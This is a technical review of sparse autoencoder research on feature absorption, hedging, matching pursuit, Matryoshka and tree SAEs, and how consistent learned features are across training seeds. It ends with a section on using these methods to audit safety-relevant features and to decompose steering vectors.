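The feature for the word "short" is a specific case of the more general feature "starts with S". Chanin and colleagues call the general feature the parent and the specific one the child. An SAE that represents them separately needs two latents for "short". If the child's atom also contains the parent's direction, one latent is enough.

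They prove that a sparsity penalty favors this arrangement. Let the perpendicular unit vectors f₁ and f₂ be the directions of the parent and child features, each of which has strength 1 when present. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be how much of the parent the child's atom contains.

| Latent | Encoder row | Atom |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | f₁ − δf₂ | f₁ |
| Child | f₂ | f₂ + δf₁ |

When only the parent is present, the latents output 1 and 0. When both are present, they output 1 − δ and 1, and the reconstruction is

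(1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂

The reconstruction is exact for every δ, but the total size of the code falls from 2 to 2 − δ. Training therefore favors raising δ to 1, where the parent latent is inactive whenever the child is present. The child's atom gets longer as δ increases, which by itself makes coefficients smaller, but the total still falls from 2 to 1.41 if every atom has length one.

Small experiments show the same thing. Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs on four perpendicular features. When the features occurred independently, each got its own latent. When one feature (the child) could occur only together with another (the parent), the SAE absorbed the parent. In *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, a blog post from the same project, the parent's latent output 0 and the child's output 1.42 when both features were present. A BatchTopK SAE, which has no sparsity penalty,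 also absorbed the parent in a slightly larger test. BatchTopK limits the number of active latents, which creates the same incentive because using one fewer latent leaves room for another feature.

Absorption can also be partial. The blog post describes a version in which the parent's strength varied slightly. A merged atom contains parent and child in a fixed ratio, so the parent's latent corrected the difference. The latent fired at 0.20 when both features had strength 1, and did not fire when the parent's strength fell to 0.75.

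Absorption doesn't require a strict hierarchy either. In another version, the parent was absent from 5% of the child's appearances. When both features were present, the parent's latent fired at 0.61 with a weak penalty and didn't fire with a penalty four times as strong. Many concepts that are only correlated could therefore absorb each other in a sparse enough SAE.

### Two ways to measure it

Chanin and colleagues measure absorption on first letters as follows:

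1. Find the main latents for a letter. Start with the best single latent and add another only if it raises the F1 of a classifier by more than 0.03, so that ordinary splits don't count as absorption.
2. Collect the words that a probe on the activations classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are silent.
3. For each word, estimate how much the model's preference for the correct letter would fall if each latent were zero.
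4. Count the word as absorbed if one latent matters much more than all the others and its atom points at least slightly along the probe's direction.

The absorption rate for a letter is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words starting with that letter that the probe recognizes. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones for Gemma-2-2B and some they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The rate was higher in sparser SAEs and in those with 65,000 latents instead of 16,000.

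The metric is conservative because it ignores cases where the main latent fires weakly or where several latents share the absorbed feature. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. By then the model has copied the letter to the position where it produces its answer, so changing the original word's activation has little effect.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of eight tests for SAEs, adapted the metric to cover all layers, partial absorption and several absorbing latents. Chanin and colleagues had outlined how to do this without altering the model. For latent i, with activation x and probe direction p, the share of the letter information that the latent supplies is

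zᵢ(dᵢ · p) / (x · p)

*On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes the benchmark's two main scores as the average proportion of a feature that other latents absorb and the degree to which features are absorbed completely. If the main latent supplies 20% of the letter information and another latent supplies 80%, the proportional score shows heavy absorption, but the original metric shows none because the main latent fired.

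### Why a smaller dictionary is not a cure

A wider dictionary has room for more latents as specific as "short", and each of them can absorb a parent feature. A narrower dictionary causes a different problem, which *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls hedging. In hedging, an atom takes in part of a correlated feature that has no latent of its own, as also happens on the synthetic benchmark.

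Suppose the parent is (1, 0), the child is (0, 1), and the child is present one fifth of the time that the parent is, as in the four-feature experiment. If the SAE has only one atom for both, the atom with the lowest average error is (0.97, 0.23), which is 13° away from the parent's direction, toward the child. The latent fires whenever the parent is present, and more strongly when the child is also present.

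### What matching pursuit does with a merged atom

Now suppose the dictionary contains the parent (1, 0) and a merged atom (0.71, 0.71). The activation is (1, 0) when only the parent is present and (1, 1) when the child is present too. The table lists the parent atom's coefficient first, then the merged atom's.

| Encoder | Code for (1, 0) | Squared error | Code for (1, 1) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
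| Atoms as detectors, with ReLU | 1 and 0.71 | 0.5 | 1 and 1.41 | 1 |
| Separate encoder weights, with ReLU | 1 and 0 | 0 | 0 and 1.41 | 0 |
| Matching pursuit | 1 and 0 | 0 | 0 and 1.41 | 0 |

An encoder that uses the atoms as detectors can't turn off the parent latent only when the child is present. The parent atom scores 1 on both activations, so no threshold can separate them. Both latents fire on (1, 1), the reconstruction is (2, 1), and training penalizes the error. An encoder with its own weights avoids this error through absorption. It uses the row (1, −1) for the parent, which subtracts the child, so the parent latent doesn't fire on (1, 1).

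The blog post's main experiment fits this account. Forcing the encoder to use the same weights as the dictionary eliminated absorption in the four-feature test. It also eliminated absorption with ten overlapping features in nine dimensions, although the reconstruction was no longer perfect. A commenter recalled that early SAEs had shared weights, and that Anthropic separated them because separate weights helped distinguish similar features.

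An MP-SAE also uses the same atoms for scoring and reconstruction, but this probably doesn't give it the same protection. On the input (1, 1), the merged atom scores 1.41 and the parent scores 1. Matching pursuit picks the merged atom and subtracts 1.41 units of it, which leaves no residual. The parent stays silent without adding any error, so the loss creates no pressure to separate the two features. This is an inference from the algorithm, since the toy experiments didn't include matching pursuit.

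Whether merging also helps depends on the number of steps. With two steps, an MP-SAE reconstructs both activations perfectly with either the atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1) or the merged dictionary. With one step, only the merged dictionary reconstructs both perfectly. In a language model, an MP-SAE has only a limited number of steps for dozens of features, so each step saved by merging can be used for another feature.

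Merging works less well when the parent and child vary in relative strength. If the parent has strength 1 and the child 0.6, matching pursuit picks 1.13 units of the merged atom and then 0.2 units of the parent, a fifth of the parent's true strength. This leaves a squared error of 0.04, whereas separate atoms would leave none. Matching pursuit still picks the merged atom first whenever the child's strength is more than 41% of the parent's.

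### Conflicting results for MP-SAEs

*From Flat to Hierarchical* gives reasons to expect the opposite, because subtracting a parent does not change the score of a child perpendicular to it. This helps only if the pursuit picks the parent first and the dictionary has a clean atom for the child. MP-SAE learned clean atoms in the low-overlap tests with a tree of twenty concepts, but it had enough steps in those tests that merging atoms would not have lowered its error.

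The results on language models were worse. In the December 2025 comparison on Gemma-2-2B, all three MP-SAEs did much worse than BatchTopK SAEs on the SAEBench absorption metric, and Matryoshka SAEs did best. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) also reports that MP-SAEs did significantly worse than TopK SAEs on absorption and splitting. The developer who ran the Gemma comparison suggested that a more flexible encoder may be better at absorbing features, which would also help explain the MP-SAEs' better reconstruction.

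A limited number of steps can't be the whole explanation. Two of the Gemma MP-SAEs also scored badly, even though they usually stopped when the residual was small enough and so had less to gain from saving steps than the one that always took 85 steps. None of the three was penalized for a merged atom.

The MP-SAEs' absorption scores also partly reflect the same weakness as their poor sparse probing results. The metric starts with latents that predict a letter well. If an MP-SAE spreads "starts with S" over many latents, even the best of them will miss many words, while others supply the letter information. The metric could count this as absorption even if no specific concept had absorbed a general one. Inspecting the words that the main latents missed, as Chanin and colleagues did with "short", would show whether absorption had occurred.

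### Refining codes on a fixed dictionary

Sun and colleagues also measured absorption when they tested ISTA, a non-greedy method, on a fixed dictionary. The rates below, like their other figures, come from the machine-written summary of *The Price of Amortized inference in Sparse Autoencoders*.

| SAE | Inference | Absorption rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, JumpReLU | Encoder | 0.923 |
| Gemma-2-2B, JumpReLU | Encoder plus ISTA | 0.000 |
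| Pythia-160M, TopK | Encoder | 0.225 |
| Pythia-160M, TopK | Encoder plus ISTA | 0.134 |
| Pythia-160M, LocA-SAE | Several encoders | 0.055 |

The abstract of *The Price of Amortized inference in Sparse Autoencoders* supports the direction of these changes. It describes various faults as "significantly mitigated" but contains no figures, so the fall from 0.923 to 0.000 is reported only in the summary.

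Both the starting and final rates in that fall are suspicious. *A is for Absorption* defines the rate so that 0.923 means the main latents failed to activate on at least 92% of the words that the probe recognized. The "starts with S" latent had an F1 of 0.81, which is possible only if it activated on at least 68% of its words. A rate above 0.9 is possible, since the summary also gives 0.916 for a standard SAE late in training with a strong sparsity penalty, but an SAE that bad is a weak baseline.

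An absorption rate of zero can mean several things. The main latents may now fire on all the words they used to miss, which would be a real improvement. They may also fire on many words that start with other letters, since the absorption rate doesn't count false alarms. Or the refined code may spread the letter information across so many latents that none qualifies as the absorber. The summary describes the metric only as whether related latents fire when the dominant one doesn't, so it's unclear how the metric treats partial or shared absorption. Measuring the main latents' precision and recall before and after refinement would distinguish these cases.

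ISTA can plausibly remove some absorption but not all of it. With the merged atom (0.71, 0.71), the only exact code for (1, 1) sets the parent's coefficient to zero, so even a perfect solver would miss the parent. Adding a clean child atom to the dictionary wouldn't help, because ISTA penalizes total coefficient size, which is 2 for the parent and child together but 1.41 for the merged atom.

Refinement helps when the atom contains less of the parent than the encoder's behavior implies. Suppose the child's atom is (0.45, 0.89), which is the child plus half of the parent, but the encoder turns the parent off completely. The exact code for (1, 1) has 1.12 units of this atom and 0.5 units of the parent, so ISTA with a small penalty restores the parent to nearly 0.5. Matching pursuit also recovers the parent on its second step, with a coefficient of 0.4.

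The BatchTopK results in the summary are consistent with the idea that better inference can't remove all absorption. Absorption was 0.110 after 5 ISTA updates and 0.121 after 50, although the reconstruction error fell by about 90%.

The results for MP-SAEs and for ISTA may therefore be compatible. On a fixed dictionary, a solver can correct an encoder that sets a parent feature to zero too readily. If the dictionary trains together with the solver, the atoms can merge until the best code no longer activates the parent. Greedy selection may matter less than retraining, because the penalty in ISTA also favors merged atoms. Researchers could test this by measuring absorption with the same metric for the encoder, ISTA and matching pursuit on one frozen Gemma dictionary, then again after retraining the dictionary with each method.

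### Matryoshka and tree-structured SAEs

Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption while keeping a one-pass encoder. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) train nested groups of latents, each of which must reconstruct the activation on its own. The smallest group therefore tends to learn general features.

Suppose the parent's latent forms the smallest group and the child's latent belongs only to a larger one. On the activation (1, 1), the small group has a squared error of 2 if the parent does not fire and 1 if it does. The loss is therefore higher when the parent does not fire, even if the full dictionary could reconstruct the activation without it. This protection applies only when the parent belongs to a smaller group than the child. If they enter at the same level, merging them can still lower the loss.

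In a toy test with several parent and child features, Bussmann and colleagues found that an ordinary SAE absorbed the parent features and a Matryoshka SAE did not. Karvonen and colleagues compared more than 200 one-pass SAEs of seven kinds on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. Matryoshka SAEs had the best absorption scores on Gemma, although they reconstructed the activations slightly less well than most others. Absorption in ordinary SAEs gets worse as the dictionary grows, but Matryoshka SAEs' advantage on tests of concept separation increased with dictionary size.

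The drawback is probably hedging in the small groups. The smallest group is in effect a narrow SAE, so its atom for a parent feature may tilt toward the child features, as in the earlier example with the 13° tilt. The latent then fires when it should, but its direction is less suitable for interventions.

Cao and colleagues enforce the hierarchy directly in their Tree SAE, where a child latent can fire only if its parent latent does. A barely active parent would satisfy this rule, so the training loss also requires the upper levels of the tree to reconstruct the activation by themselves. Tree SAEs matched or beat the best existing SAEs on absorption at many dictionary sizes.

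Cao and colleagues also show that two latents firing together is weak evidence of a hierarchy. In one of their SAEs, a latent for times and dates fired weakly whenever a latent for words such as "Republican" and "Democrat" fired, although the two concepts are unrelated. They found such false pairs in earlier designs too, including MP-SAE. A proposed parent and child should therefore also have related directions.

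A similar loss might work for matching pursuit. The developer who ran the Gemma comparison suggested a Matryoshka version of MP-SAE but didn't test one. An MP-SAE could, for example, learn to reconstruct the activation from a small group of atoms before it uses the rest. Unlike the current loss, this would penalize it for leaving a parent inactive.

### When the parent replaces the children

*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula for when absorption sets in, but uses the word in a different sense. There, a general latent such as "fruit" replaces the specific ones for apples, bananas and pears, so the SAE loses the children instead of the parent.

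They describe each child as the parent's direction plus a perpendicular detail of size α. Suppose k children are present and every active latent costs λ. Using one latent per child gives no error and costs λk. Using only the parent costs λ and leaves a squared error of α²k, because all the details are missing. The parent alone is cheaper when

λ > α²k / (k − 1)

For α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 with two children present and about 0.31 with five. With one child present, dropping the detail never helps, because each code uses one latent.

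An appendix to *HiPACE* states that the formula doesn't predict the kind of absorption that Chanin and colleagues found. The two-feature example gives a different condition for that kind. Merging the parent and child uses one fewer latent and leaves an error of half the squared difference between their strengths, so merging is favored when λ is larger than that error. If the strengths are always equal, any positive penalty is enough to favor merging.

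The evidence for the formula is strongest on synthetic data. When the two losses were compared directly, the results matched the formula to within 15% in all 30 settings, though this mainly checks the derivation. SAEs trained on such data switched close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. On Pythia-160M, Zhang and colleagues compared the formula's predictions with how closely atoms matched parent and child concepts from WordNet, a database of word meanings. In word families held back for testing, the correlations were −0.61 for layer 6 and −0.91 for layer 11, both with the predicted sign.

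Zhang and colleagues developed that measure after their preregistered test failed. That test, based on which latent fired most strongly for each word, gave a correlation of +0.41, where they had required −0.6 or lower. They traced the result partly to the size of the word families. The later measure therefore needs confirmation on other models, although the held-back families give some protection against overfitting.

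The theory also suggests a drawback of Matryoshka SAEs. If the smallest group always represents the parent, the SAE omits a child's detail when λ exceeds α². For α = 0.5, this threshold is 0.25, half that of an ordinary SAE with two children present. Matryoshka training may therefore make the general latent more reliable but the specific ones easier to lose.

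## Whether repeated runs find the same features

If one SAE has a latent that seems to detect deception, but a second SAE trained on the same activations has nothing like it, the latent might reflect an accident of training rather than a property of the model. Before relying on it, an auditor would want to know how much the results depend on the random seed, which sets the starting weights and often the order of the training data.

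Results could vary in three ways. Retraining could produce different atoms, the same dictionary could give different codes for the same activation, or a tiny change in the activation could change the code a lot. The second is a minor concern because encoders and pursuits are both deterministic, apart from rounding differences on some hardware. Determinism doesn't rule out the other two.

### How a near-tie changes a greedy code

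A pursuit commits to one atom at each step. If two atoms have almost the same score, a tiny change in the activation can reverse their order and change every later pick. Take four atoms in a plane:

e₁ = (1, 0), e₂ = (0, 1), u = (0.707, 0.707), v = (0.707, −0.707)

| Activation | Score of e₁ | Score of u | First pick | Second pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.92, 0.38) | 0.920 | 0.919 | 0.92 of e₁ | 0.38 of e₂ |
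| (0.92, 0.39) | 0.920 | 0.926 | 0.93 of u | 0.37 of v |

The two activations differ by about 1%, but their codes share no atoms. Each code reconstructs its activation exactly, so the reconstruction error does not reveal this difference. Orthogonal matching pursuit has the same problem. Its refit changes nothing here because the two atoms in each code are perpendicular.

The outputs of non-greedy methods change more smoothly in this case. With a very small penalty, ISTA gives 0.54 units each of e₁ and u for the first activation, and 0.53 and 0.55 for the second. A ReLU encoder's output also changes gradually. A TopK encoder's output can jump when two latents swap places at the cutoff, but the other latents keep nearly the same values.

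Stability doesn't make a code correct. An encoder that returned the same code for every activation would be stable but useless. In the example, nothing in the activation shows which atoms the model used.

Near-ties should be more common when a dictionary contains many overlapping atoms, as MP-SAE dictionaries do according to *From Flat to Hierarchical*. Near-ties are harmful when the tied atoms have different meanings. If the atoms are near-duplicates, it may not matter much which one the pursuit picks.

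### Matching atoms between runs

The order of atoms in a dictionary is arbitrary, so atom 500 in one run has no special connection to atom 500 in another. Researchers first calculate the cosine similarity between every atom in one dictionary and every atom in the other. They then pair the atoms in one of two ways:

- Best-match pairing gives each atom its most similar counterpart, and several atoms can share the same one.
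- One-to-one pairing maximizes the total similarity of the pairs, as in the MCC, using the Hungarian algorithm.

The choice between best-match and one-to-one pairing matters when one run splits a concept into two atoms and the other run has only one. Suppose the single atom has cosines of 0.90 and 0.85 with the two. Best-match pairing counts both atoms as found again. One-to-one pairing can match only one of them to the single atom, so the other is paired with a leftover atom, perhaps with a cosine of 0.1.

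Some studies report the average cosine of the pairs. Others count the pairs with a cosine above a threshold, often 0.7, or an angle of about 45°. This is a loose standard for calling two directions the same, but it is far above chance. As calculated earlier, the best match for a random direction among 4,096 random atoms in 768 dimensions has a cosine of about 0.13.

After pairing the atoms, researchers can also compare the codes. One measure is the correlation between the coefficients of paired atoms across many activations. Another is the overlap between the sets of latents that fire, which is the number that fire in both runs divided by the number that fire in either. If each run uses 40 latents and the overlap is 0.4, the runs share about 23 latents.

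### How much ordinary SAEs change

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found that two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the language model Llama 3 8B with different seeds shared only about 30% of their features. Lim, Dasari and colleagues summarize Paulo and Belrose's other findings in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026): TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than ReLU SAEs with the same sparsity, and runs agreed less when SAEs used more latents per activation but agreed more when training lasted longer.

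Lim and colleagues found the same effects of sparsity and training length in their own experiments. They trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents on Pythia-70M, using three seeds for each sparsity level. They called a latent stable if its atom had a match with a cosine of at least 0.7 in both of the other runs. These are the results after a billion tokens:

| Latents per activation | Dead latents | Stable latents |
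|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.2% | 64% |
| 128 | 1.4% | 56% |
| 256 | 69% | 3% |

Dead latents don't fully explain the collapse at 256, since only about 16% of the latents that still fired were stable. A likelier reason is that a code that uses 256 latents is hardly sparse when the activations have just 512 dimensions, so the preference for sparsity does little to narrow down the dictionary.

With 64 latents per activation, the stable share was 56% to 67% on two larger Pythia models and GPT-2 Small. These figures may overstate stability, because all the runs used the training data in the same order and differed only in their starting weights.

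A larger dictionary may give researchers more atoms to inspect without adding many that another run would find. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, counted the atoms that recurred across three seeds with an average cosine above 0.7. As dictionaries grew, this number rose slowly or leveled off for most kinds of SAE, especially on vision models. A ReLU SAE on CLIP had only about 4,000 such atoms out of 12,288.

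### Crowded atoms recur more often

Training several SAEs takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues looked for ways to predict from a single run which atoms would recur in others. The best predictor was neighbor crowding, an atom's average cosine with its ten nearest neighbors in the same dictionary. Atoms in crowded regions were more likely to recur. They had expected the opposite, because an isolated direction seemed like one that every run would have to find.

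If we pick one stable and one unstable latent at random, the stable one has the more crowded atom about 82% of the time. Firing frequency alone identifies the stable one 61% of the time, and combining crowding, firing frequency and four other simple statistics identifies it 87% of the time.

Lim and colleagues tested whether crowded atoms seem stable only because they have many possible matches nearby. They rotated the other run's dictionary at random, which kept its crowding but destroyed any real correspondence. After the rotation, no pair reached a cosine of 0.7, and crowding no longer predicted which atoms had the closest matches. Without the rotation, matched latents also fired on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the correlation with the second-best match was at most 0.03.

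Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) suggest another explanation, that different runs may find the same small subspace but different individual directions within it. But if stable atoms were arbitrary directions from a shared subspace, their latents shouldn't fire so consistently on the same inputs.

The predictor transfers fairly well to other models. A classifier fitted on Pythia-70M was nearly as accurate on Pythia-410M as one fitted on Pythia-410M itself. On GPT-2 Small, its accuracy was below chance at first but reached 77% after Lim and colleagues rescaled the statistics for that model. They tested only TopK SAEs. In a greedy pursuit, crowding could have a drawback, because an atom with close neighbors is also more likely to nearly tie with another atom for selection. Its direction might recur in every run while its coefficient remained unreliable.

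### The same atoms can give different codes

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) calls an SAE nearly identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data would give almost the same dictionary and codes, ignoring the order and sign of the atoms. The paper proves that a stable dictionary is not enough. For instance, two runs could learn the same four atoms from the near-tie example, but one encoder could use e₁ and e₂ where the other used u and v, with perfect reconstruction in both cases.

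The identifiable SAE (iSAE) makes two changes to a TopK SAE. It allows negative coefficients, so one atom can represent both a direction and its opposite, and it penalizes overlap between atoms that the encoder is likely to use together. A second version, iSAE-ME, also replaces the one-pass encoder with five trained steps similar to LISTA, a non-greedy method.

Nelson and colleagues also ran orthogonal matching pursuit, a greedy method, on the dictionaries from each run. This compares it with the trained encoder on the same pairs of dictionaries. All the SAEs had 4,096 atoms and used 40 per activation. The AbsTopK SAE in the table allows negative coefficients but has no overlap penalty.

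| Activations | SAE | Average cosine of atoms | Code overlap, encoder | Code overlap, pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | TopK | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Synthetic | AbsTopK | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.91 |
| Synthetic | iSAE-ME | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pythia-160M | TopK | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Pythia-160M | AbsTopK | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Pythia-160M | iSAE | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Pythia-160M | iSAE-ME | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
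| DINOv2 | TopK | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| DINOv2 | iSAE | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.39 |

On synthetic data, pursuit gave much more consistent codes than the one-pass encoder once the dictionary was nearly right. This test put the TopK SAE at a disadvantage because the synthetic features could have negative amounts, which its latents can't represent.

On real activations the result reversed, and the encoder's codes agreed more across runs than the pursuit's for every SAE. Near-ties could explain part of this, because retraining changes the atoms slightly, which can reverse the order of two candidates with close scores. Consistent with this, the overlap penalty raised the pursuit's agreement on Pythia from 0.40 to 0.47 even though the atoms became slightly less stable. But the encoders also had the advantage of training together with these dictionaries. To test the effect of near-ties directly, one could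 add a little noise to real activations and count how many latents change under each method.

The multistep encoder was almost perfectly stable on synthetic data, but it made the codes less stable on both real models, even though it had the lowest reconstruction error. Nelson and colleagues think the remaining obstacle is optimization rather than the encoder's design. Stability didn't improve concept detection. On Pythia, the TopK SAE had a sparse probing accuracy of 0.909 and iSAE had 0.907.

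### MP-SAE across seeds

Choi and colleagues compared MP-SAE with one-pass SAEs across seeds at about the same L0. They also introduced a non-greedy method, Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL), which computes codes with FISTA throughout training. It then refits the coefficients without the sparsity penalty and discourages atoms that fire together from becoming too similar. The table shows results for CLIP, with 12,288 atoms, about 128 latents per activation and three seeds.

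| Method | Average cosine of atoms | Correlation of codes |
|---|---|---|
| ConSDL | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| MP-SAE | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| iSAE | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| TopK | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| ReLU | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| BatchTopK | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Matryoshka | 0.27 | 0.18 |

MP-SAE's atoms were more consistent than those of any one-pass SAE, but its codes were less consistent than all others except the Matryoshka SAE's. Choi and colleagues found the same general pattern when they averaged over two vision models, two language models and several dictionary sizes and sparsity levels. MP-SAE's atoms were nearly as consistent as ConSDL's, but its codes were much less consistent.

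Pairing the latents by the images that activated them, instead of by direction, barely changed the ranking, although iSAE moved slightly ahead of MP-SAE on atoms. Paired MP-SAE latents had a cosine of 0.65 between their average activations on 50,000 images, and only TopK and ConSDL scored higher. Paired latents from different MP-SAE runs therefore responded to fairly similar images, but their exact values for each image patch matched poorly, as we would expect if overlapping atoms often substituted for one another.

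Two aspects of the experiment make it hard to attribute the results to greedy selection alone. Choi and colleagues trained the MP-SAEs with only 10 or 32 selection steps, then ran them for as many steps as needed to reach the target L0. At 128 latents per activation, most picks therefore came from steps beyond those used in training. The MP-SAEs also contained many near-duplicate atoms. These can raise the average cosine, because several copies of the same direction in each run all find good matches, but they can also lower the correlation between codes, because each run may use a different copy.

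An ablation of ConSDL on CLIP shows how much duplicates matter. Without the similarity penalty, the average cosine was 0.85, higher than the full method's 0.78, but about 5,600 atoms were duplicates, compared with one in the full method. The full method's code correlation in the ablation was 0.66 instead of 0.74, still well above MP-SAE's.

Solving for each code separately is not enough to make the results repeatable. On Pythia-160M, FISTA without the refit or the similarity penalty had an average cosine of only 0.29 and left 9,767 of the 12,288 atoms dead. Adding the refit removed the dead atoms and raised the cosine to 0.84, so the penalty on total coefficient size had evidently disrupted learning. In the largest setting timed on Pythia, ConSDL took about 11 times as long to train as a ReLU SAE.

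A fairer test of greedy inference would train MP-SAEs with the same number of inference steps as in the evaluation and count each group of duplicates once. Researchers could then take the dictionaries from several seeds of each method and compute codes with the encoder, matching pursuit, orthogonal matching pursuit and ISTA, all at the same L0. This would separate the effects of the dictionary and inference, which the MP-SAE comparison does not do.

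In Choi and colleagues' probing tests, too, the more consistent methods were not always more useful. MP-SAE was among the best methods on the two vision models and the worst on both language models. ConSDL usually came close to the best one-pass SAEs but had no general advantage over them.

### Comparing ITDA dictionaries

Each ITDA atom is labeled with its source prompt and token, so researchers can compare two dictionaries by counting the labels they share, even if the dictionaries come from different models whose activations are not directly comparable. Leask and colleagues divide the number of atoms in both dictionaries by the number in at least one, the same overlap measure as for codes.

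Dictionaries from copies of GPT-2 with the same design but different random starting weights had an overlap of 0.56 to 0.59, calculated after combining the dictionaries from all layers. For dictionaries of equal size, this means about 72% to 74% of the atoms were the same. The overlap between GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium was 0.46 to 0.47. Using the dictionaries to match layers between two copies of GPT-2 Medium gave the correct layer 89% of the time, compared with 78% and 61% for the two strongest existing methods.

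These experiments varied the language model, so they don't measure how repeatable ITDA is on a single model. With the same model, the same prompts in the same order and a fixed starting dictionary, ITDA should build the same dictionary every time, because it has no random weights. Changing the order could change the result. Suppose two activations of length one are (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.44), and the error threshold is 0.25. Whichever comes first enters the dictionary. It can then reconstruct the other with a squared error of 0.19, which is below the threshold, so the other isn't added.

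Two runs with different prompt orders could contain nearly the same direction under different labels. Matching atoms by label would treat the two as different, while matching them by cosine similarity would make them a good match, at 0.9. A rerun test should report both measures. Leask and colleagues suspect that data order could matter a lot but did not test it.

ITDA dictionaries have been compared across successive stages of the Pythia models' training. For the first two layers, the overlap with the final dictionary approached 1 during the last third of training. Small changes in activations therefore needn't disrupt an ITDA dictionary, at least in early layers. The comparison covered only which atoms enter the dictionary, so it doesn't show whether the codes stayed the same.

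### Training for agreement

Agreement between runs is useful evidence if features that recur are more likely to be real. Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on synthetic data with 512 features in 256 dimensions. They trained two TopK SAEs and found a correlation of 0.63 between how well an atom matched one in the other SAE and how well it matched a true feature. About 15 atoms in each SAE closely matched atoms in the other but resembled no true feature, so two runs can make the same mistake. Their latents rarely fired, so checking firing rates would help catch them.

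Choi and colleagues found a stronger relationship across their synthetic experiments. Methods whose runs agreed on atoms also tended to recover the true atoms, with a correlation of 0.90. The corresponding correlation for codes was 0.99. These figures compare whole methods across easy and hard datasets, so they don't measure how likely an individual recurring latent is to be real.

Marks and colleagues used agreement as a training goal. Their method, mutual feature regularization, trains several SAEs at once and penalizes differences between their atoms. It also restarts an SAE if too many latents stay inactive early in training. On synthetic data, the SAEs recovered more of the true features. On GPT-2 Small, the reconstruction error fell from 0.00160 to 0.00132 for the sparsest SAE but rose from 0.00105 to 0.00114 for the least sparse one. All of these SAEs were poor, since using their reconstructions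 raised the model's loss from 3.12 to at least 9.4.

Agreement between SAEs trained this way is not independent evidence that their shared atoms are real, because the penalty pushes them to agree whether or not the atoms are real. A fair check would compare groups of SAEs, with each group trained separately from the others.

Archetypal SAEs, which Thomas Fel and colleagues proposed in 2025, require each dictionary atom to be a weighted average of real activations or, in practice, of cluster centers that summarize them. This limits the directions that different runs can learn. Nelson and colleagues note that Fel and colleagues found more stable dictionaries by the cosine measure. Choi and colleagues tried to include the method in their comparison but could not get stable enough results in their settings. Both archetypal SAEs and ITDA tie atoms to the data, but an archetypal atom can average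 many activations, while an ITDA atom copies one.

Xiangchen Song and colleagues argued in a 2025 position paper that interpretability researchers should prioritize consistency between runs. They found that TopK dictionaries could be fairly stable, but that their stability varied a lot with the training setup, which may help explain why Paulo and Belrose's 30% is so much lower than some later figures. A standard test would need to fix the matching rule, the threshold and the data order. It would also need to cover codes as well as atoms, because on CLIP a test of atoms alone would rank MP-SAE above every one-pass SAE, even though MP-SAE's codes were among the least repeatable.

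## What audits of safety-relevant features can rest on

An auditor uses codes to support claims about a model, for example that it represented a request as harmful or a situation as a test. Most attempts to use pursuit on safety-relevant material concern steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behavior. A steering vector is usually the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting sets of prompts. A good decomposition into atoms would show what the vector changes.

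### Taking steering vectors apart

Google DeepMind started with the ordinary SAE encoder and two vectors for GPT-2 XL. The first vector was the difference between the activations for "Anger" and "Calm". On the "Anger" activation, a latent that clearly represented anger accounted for 16% of the total latent activity. Adding only that latent's atom produced angry text more reliably than adding the whole vector, when both did the same damage to the model's predictions.

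The second vector came from the sentences "I talk about weddings constantly" and "I do not talk about weddings constantly". The encoder found several wedding latents, but a vector built from the interpretable latents alone steered much worse than the original. Subtracting the top three to five latents that fired only on the negative sentence improved the steering drastically, and DeepMind could not explain why.

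DeepMind encoded each sentence separately. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, encoded the difference itself. They used 340 pairs of prompts to make a steering vector for corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction, in Gemma 2 2B, then encoded that vector and a vector of zeros.

| Latent | Corrigibility vector | Vector of zeros |
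|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 95.04 | 89.06 |
| 15603 | 36.34 | 35.94 |
| 7589 | 18.89 | 19.80 |
| 2350 | 11.35 | 10.74 |

The two codes are nearly the same, so they reflect the encoder's bias rather than corrigibility. Activations on ordinary text have a large negative component along the direction of latent 4888, and the encoder adds a bias of 86.2 to cancel it. Subtracting one activation from another removes that component, but the encoder still adds the bias, and making the steering vector longer doesn't bring the component back.

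A pursuit has no encoder bias, so it avoids this error. Mayne and colleagues also found that a difference between two activations contains negative amounts of some features, and a pursuit doesn't automatically avoid that problem. Of the latents that fired on either set of corrigibility prompts, 51.2% fired more strongly on the negative set. An SAE can't give a latent a negative value, and it may activate an unrelated latent instead. Latent 14004 fired mainly on the negative prompts, so the difference vector contains a negative amount of it. The encoder gave it zero and activated latent 3517, which rarely fired on either set but points in roughly the opposite direction to latent 14004 (cosine −0.82).

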